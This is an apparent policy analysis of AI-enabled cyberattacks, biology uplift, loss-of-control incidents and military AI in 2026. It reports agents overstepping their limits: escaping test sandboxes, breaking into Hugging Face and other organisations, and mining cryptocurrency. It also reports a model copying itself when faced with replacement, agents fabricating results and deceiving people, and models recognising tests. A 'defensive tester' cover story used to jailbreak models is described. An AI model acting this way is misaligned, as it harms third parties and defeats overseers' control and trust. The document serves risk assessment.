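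The right figure depends on the decision. An official who can restrict only this model should use five, because the criminals would switch to the alternative. An official deciding how much to spend on defending against AI-assisted crime should use ten.

Relying on the smaller figure can also excuse too much. If one company's release raises the success rate from 2% to 2.5% and a second company's release raises it to 3%, each company can truthfully say that it added only five break-ins per 1,000 attempts, even though the two releases together added ten.

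A model may also change the number of attempts. Suppose the success rate stays at 2%, but agents let the same criminals make 5,000 attempts in the time they used to need for 1,000. They now get 100 break-ins instead of 20, and a tester who measured only the success rate would find no added risk at all. A fuller calculation therefore needs three quantities:

harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

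The marginal risk is this harm with the new model minus the harm with the best alternative.

In cyberattacks, the number of attempts seems to be changing most. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, said that attack tools built on AI agents let attackers work faster, against more organizations and along more routes. CISA also said the tools do not change the techniques attackers use or the flaws they target.

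### The campaign against 14 countries

Much of the evidence from late 2026 involves ARTEX, a program that tests a network's defenses by attacking it. Soha's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*, a Vietnamese summary of an FBI alert, reports that a developer published ARTEX in July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October, when copies were already spreading. ARTEX is a harness with no AI model of its own. The operator connects a model, and ARTEX gives it a way to run commands, a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks, and a shared record of what the agents have found.

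CrowdStrike attributes the campaign to Vapor Panda, its name for an espionage group with links to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) summarizes the firm's account. Over 11 days starting on 17 October, the group used one ARTEX controller against more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications providers, and American defense and semiconductor companies. The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike as counting 19 organizations in the United States, some in the nuclear and financial sectors.

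The attackers ran ARTEX mostly on a DeepSeek model. The agents chose and ran commands, and when one route into a network failed, they tried another. In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens of text. *CrowdStrike* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers as saying that a hacker typing by hand issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The article appeared in The Vanguard USA, a little-known outlet relaying the trade publication CyberScoop.

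Vapor Panda had been active since 2021, and CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI tools before. The techniques were familiar, and a person directed the work in Chinese. At a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent login keys from a leaked 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. The keys still worked, probably because the victim had never replaced them. So the model probably contributed speed, persistence and breadth more than any skill the group had lacked.

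The number of successful break-ins is uncertain. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organizations, which is the safer minimum. The Vanguard USA puts the number compromised at about 140, but that includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attack had worked. The link to China is CrowdStrike's judgment and does not establish who gave the orders.

Press accounts do not establish whether the attackers ran DeepSeek's model on their own machines or paid for DeepSeek's online service. If they used the service, DeepSeek could in principle have noticed the traffic and closed the account, so the missing safeguard was monitoring. If they ran a private copy, nobody could have cut them off. People who cite the case as proof that open weights are dangerous assume the attackers ran a private copy. The group also used another commercial model that CrowdStrike could not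 identify, so part of the work may have been done with a different developer's model, possibly an American one.

### The South Korean banks

Between late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several South Korean financial institutions and stole customers' data. CrowdStrike also investigated this case but did not attribute it to a known group. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, the firm judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It based this on the attacker's Chinese-made tool and Chinese-language prompts, neither of which is evidence of Chinese government involvement.

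The attacker left some of his files open on the internet, so the record of what he used is unusually good. He ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash to find weaknesses and break into particular services. At one bank he entered a system that brokers use to check on loan applications, and at another he entered a mobile system for employees. He also used Grok 4.6, an American model, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 through Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets an AI model write and run software.

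The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, a Reuters story, adds that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. But users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so using it does not prove that Anthropic's model answered every question. The attacker used models from both countries, and the press accounts do not separate what each model contributed.

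Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 customers were affected, Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000, and Kookmin and Hana reported 119 and 89. These add up to a little over 65,000, close to the FBI's total of about 67,000 for the Korean campaign. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) lists names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits among the data exposed at Shinhan. The theft caused harm, though the reports describe stolen information rather than stolen money.

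Much less is certain about the attacker. In one session, he asked for a security researcher's résumé for a 26-year-old in Maoming, a city in southern China. CrowdStrike thought the details were probably his own. But he had first entered a birth date that would have made him 19, and a man who answered the phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. Korean police had not ruled out an organized group. The number of victims is also unsettled. The Korea Times counted at least five lenders breached, and Reuters counted at least nine banks targeted.

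The House Homeland Security Committee calls South Korea "an early warning" for the United States. That seems fair as a warning about crime, but the case is poor evidence of a hostile state's intentions. If CrowdStrike is right that one person was responsible, he attacked several banks within days using tools anyone could get.

### Attacks in the United States

The FBI warned American organizations about ARTEX on 13 November. Its alert describes intruders who went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, according to The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks* (2026). In one case, attackers compromised the ConnectWise Cloud Backup service and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer systems. The FBI named no government, but iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise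 compromise to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group separate from Vapor Panda.

Soha's summary of the alert also bears on marginal risk. ARTEX's documentation describes connections to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, yet security researchers found that attackers mostly chose Chinese ones, above all DeepSeek's Flash series. The researchers attributed this to the models' capability, their low price, and how little they do to stop a user who claims to be testing a network's security. The attackers' choice suggests that Chinese models had an advantage over the alternatives, but it doesn't show how much of that advantage came from weak safeguards and how much from price. UK AISI's cost comparison in its simulated network suggests that price alone could explain a good deal of it.

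CISA said on 30 November that it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. It gave no count and named no victims, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* points out, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the incidents were.

Four days later, the New York Times reported that officials suspected hackers tied to China of using ARTEX to breach systems at several agencies, including networks the CIA and FBI use. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* includes a denial from the Chinese embassy. According to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the CIA system was unclassified, and investigators had not established whether the hackers obtained anything especially sensitive. The FBI's earlier alert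 had not connected ARTEX with these breaches. None of these accounts names the AI model, so for now the episode is evidence about hostile hackers and their tools, but not much evidence about Chinese developers' safeguards.

Agents still fail at some steps, which people then complete. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes an attacker who used a DeepSeek-driven agent to survey his targets. When login protections stopped the agent, the attacker broke in by hand using the information it had gathered. In a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the security firm Kaspersky found that a person broke in first, waited two weeks, and then installed an agent-controlled implant that helped him take over administrator accounts within four days. Google's researchers told iTnews they had no evidence of hacking without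 any human involvement.

Automated hacking matters most to organizations that were once too obscure to be worth a skilled hacker's time. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems, in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that cheap computing lets AI agents search a small organization's forgotten websites and old software as thoroughly as a person would search a government ministry's. The agents' activity is often easy to detect, and defenders may get an alert within seconds. But according to Roth, deciding to take a working system offline can still take an hour, and by then the intruder may have stolen the data.

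### The 2025 campaign run through Claude

Foreign spies have also used closed American models. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large Scale AI Orchestrated Cyberattack* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

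Both the attribution and the estimate of Claude's share come from Anthropic, which published no evidence that would let outsiders check them. It said a small number of the attacks succeeded. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, calls the operation notable but its impact unknown. The attackers used common tools, and Anthropic admitted that Claude sometimes claimed to have found login details that did not work. In a later analysis, Anthropic gave the campaign its highest risk score. The group had used only about as many techniques as attackers Anthropic considers a medium risk, but the way the agent coordinated the work set the campaign apart.

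The FBI's alert describes attackers using the same cover story on Chinese models that had fooled Claude a year earlier. The American model's trained refusals did no better against it. The difference was that attackers using Claude had to send their requests through Anthropic's computers, so Anthropic could then see the pattern, ban the accounts, notify victims and tell the government.

This advantage has limits. Anthropic noticed the campaign only after it had begun, so monitoring cut the harm short but did not prevent it. A banned group can open new accounts or move to an open-weight model. If it switches models, it loses only the abilities that the open-weight model lacks. That gap was wider in 2025 than it is now, so a ban probably slows a capable group less today. Monitoring also gives defenders early warning, which remains useful even when the attackers switch models.

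North Korean hackers may already be using AI where its developers cannot see them. The South Korean security company Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had used and experimented with language models running on its own machines. Developers cannot stop this kind of use by closing accounts. Genians did not identify the models or connect them with a particular theft.

In April 2026, before ARTEX existed, Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that the danger of AI greatly increasing China's ability to break into networks was "more hypothetical than realized" (Lohn, 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). This was a fair description of the record at the time. The autumn's cases weaken his conclusion about how many targets attackers can pursue, but they fit his other observation, that the attackers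 in the Claude campaign used ordinary techniques and gained mainly from being able to try many approaches.

### Biology

Analysts now have many cyber incidents to study, but in biology they have to rely almost entirely on tests. These tests cover an attacker's access and ability but cannot show whether anyone would attempt an attack or succeed.

Chinese models have generally answered dangerous questions about biology more readily than American ones. In early 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that a DeepSeek model was worse at withholding such information than any other model his company had tested. He did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous yet. Amodei runs a competitor and did not publish the test. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is better evidence, and it also found that the American models answered such questions less readily.

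Refusals matter only if a model could otherwise provide dangerous information, and CAISI did not check whether GLM-5.2's answers were accurate. In 2025 Shanghai AI Lab tested Chinese and foreign models against two thresholds, a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. It found no model over a red line, but it could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The lab said it would need a more detailed study of how an attack might happen before it could claim more.

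Written tests can overstate how much AI helps in practice, because laboratory work depends heavily on handling skills that are hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), a randomized trial, is the best test so far of whether AI gives beginners those skills. Between June and August 2025, the trial assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants then attempted harmless tasks that stood in for the laboratory work a weapon maker might need.

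In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. "No significant benefit" is an accurate summary, but the range includes both a slight reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling of it.

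The small number of successes explains some of this uncertainty. The completion rates correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so one or two more successes in the group with the lower rate could have reversed the order.

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that beginners with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as beginners with only the internet. The two results are compatible if models are already good at explaining and planning but much less helpful for laboratory work. In that case, a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge could gain more than a beginner, but neither study tested people like that.

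The trial's models are also old. If Chinese models trail the American frontier by six to eight months, the best Chinese models of early 2026 were roughly as able as the American models in the trial, which is mildly reassuring about that generation. The comparison is rough because the lag is estimated from general tests, not biology tests. Models from late 2026 are considerably better at planning long tasks, and nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial of them. People have also had another year to learn how to get good help from AI.

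Attempts are probably far rarer in biology, but each success could do much more damage, so even a small increase in the chance of success matters. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that ten people a year seriously try to cause an outbreak, and that a model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 2%. That would mean one extra successful attack every ten years, on average. A trial with 153 participants could not detect that increase, yet the resulting harm might exceed that of every bank breach described here. So the trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models turned beginners into weapon makers, but it can't show that the added risk from a late-2026 model is acceptably low.

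### What open weights offer defenders

The best case for open weights is that defenders need them too. After the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 when American models refused some of the work. The safeguard behind those refusals worked as intended, but its filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the victim lost time.

Running a model on its own computers also lets an organization investigate a breach without sending sensitive evidence, such as passwords and customer records, to another company. Lohn says that even major American companies choose Chinese models for ordinary business partly because they can run them on their own servers and keep sensitive data in house. Small organizations and foreign governments have another reason to use Chinese models, because American developers offer their strongest cyber models only to selected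 partners.

The episode supports giving defenders access to a model that will read malicious code without refusing, but it does not show that every powerful model should be open. Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, which scored far below the leading American models at building exploits, and an American open-weight model of similar ability would have done equally well. Developers could also have met the need by approving trusted investigators in advance and relaxing the filters for them, though a small hospital is unlikely to have applied before an emergency.

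Attackers can also benefit from a new model sooner than defenders. An attacker can use it on the day of its release, but a defender who uses it to find a software flaw still has to get a repair written, tested and installed. Lohn reports that some software maintainers had stopped paying outsiders to find flaws because AI was producing more reports than they could handle. He adds that attackers can study a published repair to learn what it fixes, then attack organizations that have not installed it. In April, he thought it was unclear which side would gain more overall.

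Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more may depend on the task. Help with reading suspicious code or checking a network for weak passwords favors defenders, who have more of that work to do and can act on the results at once. Help with building complete exploits favors attackers, at least until defenders have repaired the flaws. By that reasoning, the case for open release was fairly good for GLM-5.2 and is weaker for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developers gave defenders far less time than they needed.

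## Assessing the risk of accidents and loss of control abroad

People directed all the attacks described so far. An AI system can also break into a network that nobody told it to attack, and several American systems did so in 2026. No Chinese system is known to have done the same. An assessor has to judge how much of that difference is due to Chinese systems being less capable and how much to Chinese developers disclosing less.

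### How an accident could reach the United States

The best-supported route by which an accident abroad could harm the United States is an agent acting over the internet. For a Chinese lab's agent to damage an American organization, it would need the skill to break into a real network, access to the internet, and a task that it could complete more easily by exceeding its limits. Its operators would also have to go hours or days without noticing what it was doing. American agents have met all of these conditions. Chinese models have met several of them separately. GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, and Kimi K3 got online through a gap in a test environment. An agent in Hangzhou can reach a server in Virginia about as easily as one in San Francisco can, so distance offers little protection.

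A faulty system could also do damage through software that many organizations share, even if no agent escaped. If an American company built a faulty Chinese model into a product, or an agent added bad code to a public library, the fault would spread to everyone who installed it. The harm would be large only if many organizations relied on the same component and none caught the fault in time. This happened with ordinary software in July 2024, when a defective CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The closest AI example is small and involves an American model. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious package from Anthropic's Mythos 5, placed in a public library of Python code, ran on 15 systems.

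The case for a financial accident rests more on argument than on precedent, since no Chinese system is known to have disrupted American markets. Software can lose money faster than its owners can react. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $440 million in under an hour. But for a Chinese system to disrupt American markets, someone would have to give it authority to trade, it would have to fail badly enough to move prices, and the exchanges' automatic halts would have to fail too.

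An AI system that its developer cannot stop would be the most serious kind of accident, but it is also the kind with the least evidence. Such a system would have to evade attempts to shut it down, copy itself somewhere its developer could not reach, and find enough computing power to keep running. Researchers have seen parts of this behavior in laboratories, but there is no public report of any system, Chinese or American, that kept running despite its developer's efforts to switch it off. A runaway copy of a large model would be hard to hide today. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even a heavily compressed copy takes up more than a terabyte and needs a group of expensive chips to run. But anyone can rent computing power, and smaller models keep improving, so size may offer less protection in a few years.

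Open weights create a more ordinary version of the same problem. If a company in a third country loses track of an agent built on Kimi K3, only that company or whoever hosts its computers can stop the agent.

### What tests of Chinese systems have found

Reuters has made the widest search for warning signs in Chinese systems, drawing on more than 200 documents and interviews with a dozen experts and people familiar with the industry. Its review, published in The Straits Times in September 2026 as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits set for them. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown.

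In one experiment, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had AI agents compete for simulated customer contracts. Each agent had accurate information about its product and the customer's needs. Agents running on Alibaba's and Moonshot's models made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and those running on DeepSeek's in 84%. Deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points once the agents could learn from earlier rounds. Rates of 84% and 88% cannot rise by 20 points, so the increase must refer to another measure or a lower starting point. American models did about the same, which suggests that the contest brought out a tendency common to current models.

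A second study gave 11 agents broken tools and missing files. Agents built on both countries' models guessed at answers, simulated results or fabricated files. The researchers, from Shanghai AI Lab and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Reuters that this differed from ordinary hallucination, in which a model invents something and presents it as fact, because these agents had information showing that the task had failed. This may be the most practical finding for an American business, because an agent that reports a failed backup as complete can do harm without exceeding the limits set for it.

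Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in March 2025 that a system running on an Alibaba model had copied itself into another computing environment after coming across information that it would be replaced. Nobody had told it to make a copy. The researchers had set up the situation, and they also tested American and French models.

Two more incidents occurred while developers were building agents for use. ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba, connected an Alibaba Cloud computer to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, without instructions to do either. Security systems detected and stopped it, and there is no evidence that it established itself on the outside machine. In September 2026, DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its production training system had looked for answers through unintended channels and tried to forge user requests. The company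 tightened its access controls. ROME is the closest known case to an escape by a Chinese AI agent, and it would count as one if making an outside connection is enough.

The count of 20 studies doesn't measure how often Chinese agents misbehave, because Reuters searched for bad behavior, many of the experiments were designed to provoke it, and people outside China developed or ran some of the agents. The studies do show that the component behaviors exist, as does Irregular's later finding that GLM-5.3 ignored instructions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the signs matched those American labs were seeing, but "in less capable systems". He did not think the examples were particularly dangerous yet.

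Such tests may also become less reliable, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than in real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went in a few months from almost no ability to recognize a test to nearly the level of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it faced was probably fictional.

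### The disputed escape of Kimi K3

Much of the press has misdescribed the best-known Chinese case. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing Kimi K3 on defensive security tasks and expected the test environment to block outside access. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the model found it could reach GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It downloaded the test's official files and searched them for the solutions.

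Frontier ran the test in an environment built with Inspect, free testing software that UK AISI publishes. A UK AISI spokesperson called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users are responsible for configuring Inspect. Ding and Anderson and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) both wrongly describe the environment as the British government's. The mix-up may have come from a separate incident that UK AISI had that summer. OODA Loop's *Chinese AI model Kimi escaped its cybersecurity testing environment, researchers say* lists UK AISI with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the places where models escaped tests and hacked real targets.

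"Escape" is also a strong word for what Kimi K3 did. Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate* explains that the barrier kept outsiders from getting in but allowed the model to send requests out. The model used standard tools and did not break into anything. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, nevertheless argued that its willingness to use the gap suggested that it lacked the internal guardrails of American models. His argument would be stronger if Kimi K3 had disobeyed an explicit order to stay offline, rather than just gone online when Frontier expected that it could not.

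Kimi K3 did not hack anyone, but this is weak evidence of restraint. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) points out that the answers were freely available on the internet, so the model had no need to attack anything. We do not know how it would have behaved if the answers had been on a private server.

### The American incidents of 2026

American models have attacked private servers. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026, that its servers had been broken into that month, and OpenAI admitted responsibility days later, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The two models involved, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and the more powerful experimental system mentioned earlier, left their confinement to cheat on the test. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) adds that they reportedly found a previously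 unknown flaw in third-party software.

METR, an American research group that tests AI models, later reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. If so, a routine test led to a large attack on another company without anyone intending harm.

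Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reports. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes an earlier test, around the end of 2025, in which a company forgot to switch on its guardrails. Its agent stole login details and used them to explore the target's internal messaging and cloud accounts.

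Business Standard traces the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases to configuration mistakes by Irregular, the same security company that tested Z.ai's models. Bad configuration cannot fully explain the Hugging Face attack if the models found a new flaw. But the mistakes do suggest that some of these incidents reflect the testers' practices as much as the models' behavior, which is also true of the Kimi K3 incident.

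| System | What it was doing | What it did outside its limits | Known break-in at another organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Internal hacking test | Attacked Hugging Face | Yes |
| Anthropic's models | Misconfigured hacking tests | Entered three organizations' systems | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | Frontier Security's test | Looked up the answers on GitHub | No |
| ROME | Development | Made an outside connection and mined cryptocurrency | No |
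| DeepSeek's agents | Training | Tried to forge requests and get round safeguards | No |

### Which developers are the nearer danger

On this record, American developers are the more immediate source of accidents. Their models are more capable and are the ones known to have broken into outsiders' systems. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that if Washington had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack by American models.

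Ability probably explains part of the difference. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, told reporters in September that Chinese developers might need to make further advances before they encountered such cases. Officials at China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat in July that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind the leading American models. If ability were all that mattered, Chinese labs could expect accidents like July's between October 2026 and January 2027. They may come later, because the estimate presumably compares public models and the more powerful of OpenAI's two models was unreleased.

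American companies may also disclose more than Chinese ones. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that outsiders do not know whether China has had an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because the people involved might not report it publicly. Reuters also found that Chinese companies had not faced the same public scrutiny or employee warnings.

The American cases offer some evidence of how easily a break-in can stay hidden. OpenAI came forward only after the victim had announced the attack, so its disclosure is weak evidence of openness. Anthropic's disclosure is more informative, because outsiders might never have connected the break-ins with Claude if the company had kept quiet. Its earliest case dated from April and became widely known at the end of July. Chinese developers have shown some openness too. ROME's developers and DeepSeek both described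 their agents' misbehavior, but neither had to admit that its agents had broken into someone else's systems.

The public record therefore supports treating American labs as the larger accident risk in 2026, though less strongly than a simple count of incidents would suggest. It gives much less reason to expect them to remain the larger risk in 2027, when Chinese models may have the abilities that American models had in July.

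### What Chinese developers have to report

Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the government. The current measures took effect on 1 November 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), they cover every network operator in China, including foreign ones, once an incident passes a threshold such as a leak of more than a million citizens' personal information. Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* gives the deadline as four hours, or one hour for operators of critical infrastructure. Concealing an incident can bring severe penalties if serious harm follows, while prompt reporting can earn leniency, as Conventus Law's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China* explains.

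These rules are poorly suited to AI accidents. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces the main duties to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and Latham & Watkins says the rules apply only to incidents that harm China's public interest. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and broke into a hospital's computer network in Ohio, its developer might have no duty to report the incident if it caused no harm in China. A near miss like DeepSeek's would probably fall below the reporting threshold too.

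Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes the reporting duties as covering infrastructure inside China. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law extends that law to foreign conduct that endangers Chinese networks. Chinese law thus focuses more on harm to China from abroad than on harm to other countries from China.

China's May 2026 guidance on AI agents is more relevant to the problem, because under it agents in sensitive fields could face extra testing and product recalls. People abroad might notice a recall even if the Chinese government never explained it. But the Chinese government could still know about an accident that affected Americans well before the US government did, which is one argument for an incident hotline between the two.

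### What an undisclosed incident would look like

The Hugging Face attack was an undisclosed incident for about a week in July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Until then, Hugging Face could tell that an automated system had attacked it, but not whose system it was.

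An American victim of an accident at a Chinese lab would probably see much the same thing. Commands would arrive faster than a person could type them, often from rented computers in a third country. The intruder might behave oddly, for example by searching at length for test results while ignoring a customer database next to them. No ransom demand would follow, and the stolen data would not appear for sale. The activity might then stop suddenly when someone at the lab noticed and switched the agents off.

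None of these signs proves that an AI agent is acting without orders. Spies don't send ransom demands either, and criminals also use agents that work at machine speed. After the autumn's ARTEX campaigns, an investigator who found a DeepSeek model operating in an American network would reasonably suspect Chinese intelligence first, so an accident could look like an attack ordered by a government. Investigators could also mistake a deliberate operation for an accident, because a government caught spying could blame a runaway agent.

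Signs at the developer's end would be just as ambiguous. A lab might suddenly delay a release or restrict its own engineers' access, but both happen for ordinary reasons. Official remarks can also be unclear. For example, the internet regulator's Wang Lihong did not say in her September warning whether she meant American or Chinese companies, and she may have been referring only to the American incidents already in the news. An analyst would need several such signs at about the same time, ideally matching a victim's records, before suspecting a hidden accident.

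### What American national security professionals expect

In September 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of people who would have to respond to a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' referrals, and offered each participant $150. They received 111 completed surveys, 16 of them in interviews. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and more than 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

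Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75%. Part of that spread may come from the question, since respondents could have had quite different events in mind. Anyone who counted an agent attacking the wrong company would have to answer 100% after the July incident, while someone thinking of a system nobody can switch off could reasonably give a much lower figure.

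Respondents were more cautious about predicting the worst outcomes. About a quarter gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050, but a majority put the chance of human extinction below 1%. Thirty-nine percent were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AI reached human-level ability, and the same share were skeptical.

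According to the survey's summary, 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both, so 61% is about 34 people, or less than a third of the whole sample. The report's statement that "most" respondents think the risk already exceeds their threshold is wrong, because only 45% of the 56 put the risk above their own limit and the other 16% put it in the same range.

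The sample also probably leans towards concern. People who worry about AI have more reason to take up to 50 minutes to answer questions about it, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, supported the survey. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is unrepresentative and entirely based in the United States. The questions about control did not distinguish Chinese systems from American ones, so the answers do not show which country's developers these officials fear more. The survey closed on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face announced the attack, and opinions may have changed since.

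A survey like this can show what a well-connected group of officials and experts believed at the time, which helps predict what they will support. Most of them have worked in government, so they can judge how prepared it is. Their experience does not make them good at forecasting catastrophes, and nobody has a track record of predicting one caused by AI. When asked whether operators could detect an agent that exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behavior, 48% said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. In written comments, respondents also pointed to the lack of any process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign. Emergency plans would have to include one.

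## Assessing military use by rival states

Armed forces connect AI to weapons, so a fault that would be merely embarrassing in a laboratory can kill people. Without adequate safeguards, a system could misidentify a target or report an attack that isn't happening, without anyone correcting the error in time. A rival's military AI can also endanger Americans when it works as intended, for example by helping Chinese missiles find American ships in a war over Taiwan, but that danger comes from the rival's military strength, not from missing safeguards.

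People often confuse evidence that AI strengthens a rival's military with evidence that the AI lacks adequate safeguards. CNAS mostly discusses how much Chinese models could help with planning and targeting, which is evidence about strength. A procurement notice for a targeting tool is also evidence about strength, and it does not show how carefully the unit will test the tool. Unreliable AI could even make China a weaker opponent in a planned war while making an unplanned war more likely.

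A response to one danger can worsen the other. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that the United States invest in deceiving Chinese sensors and hold talks with China to reduce the chance of miscalculation. Decoys would make American ships harder to find, but in a crisis they could give Chinese software a false picture of what the fleet was doing.

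### How errors would do harm

A drone that selects its own target compares the image from its camera with patterns it learned in training. Smoke, snow or camouflage can change the image enough for the software to mistake an ambulance for a military truck. An operator with a video link may be able to call off the attack, but a drone diving at 100 kilometers an hour covers the last 500 meters in 18 seconds. Armies give drones onboard target selection largely because jamming cuts that link, so the operator is least able to correct a mistake in the conditions for which the army bought the drone.

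Commanders usually have more time to question decision-support software, which sorts intelligence, suggests targets and drafts plans. The typical failure is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defense system classified a returning British jet as an incoming missile. The crew had the final decision, but they accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

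A fast campaign leaves less time to question each target. CNAS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude assisted American targeting in Iran in 2026, when US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average. Many officers worked in parallel and had probably planned some strikes in advance, so each target may have received much more than 86 seconds of attention. But a rival that tried to match this pace with fewer trained staff would have to rely more on the software.

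The main failure in early warning is a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a malfunction. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a leader might have ten minutes or less to decide after officers have assessed the warning.

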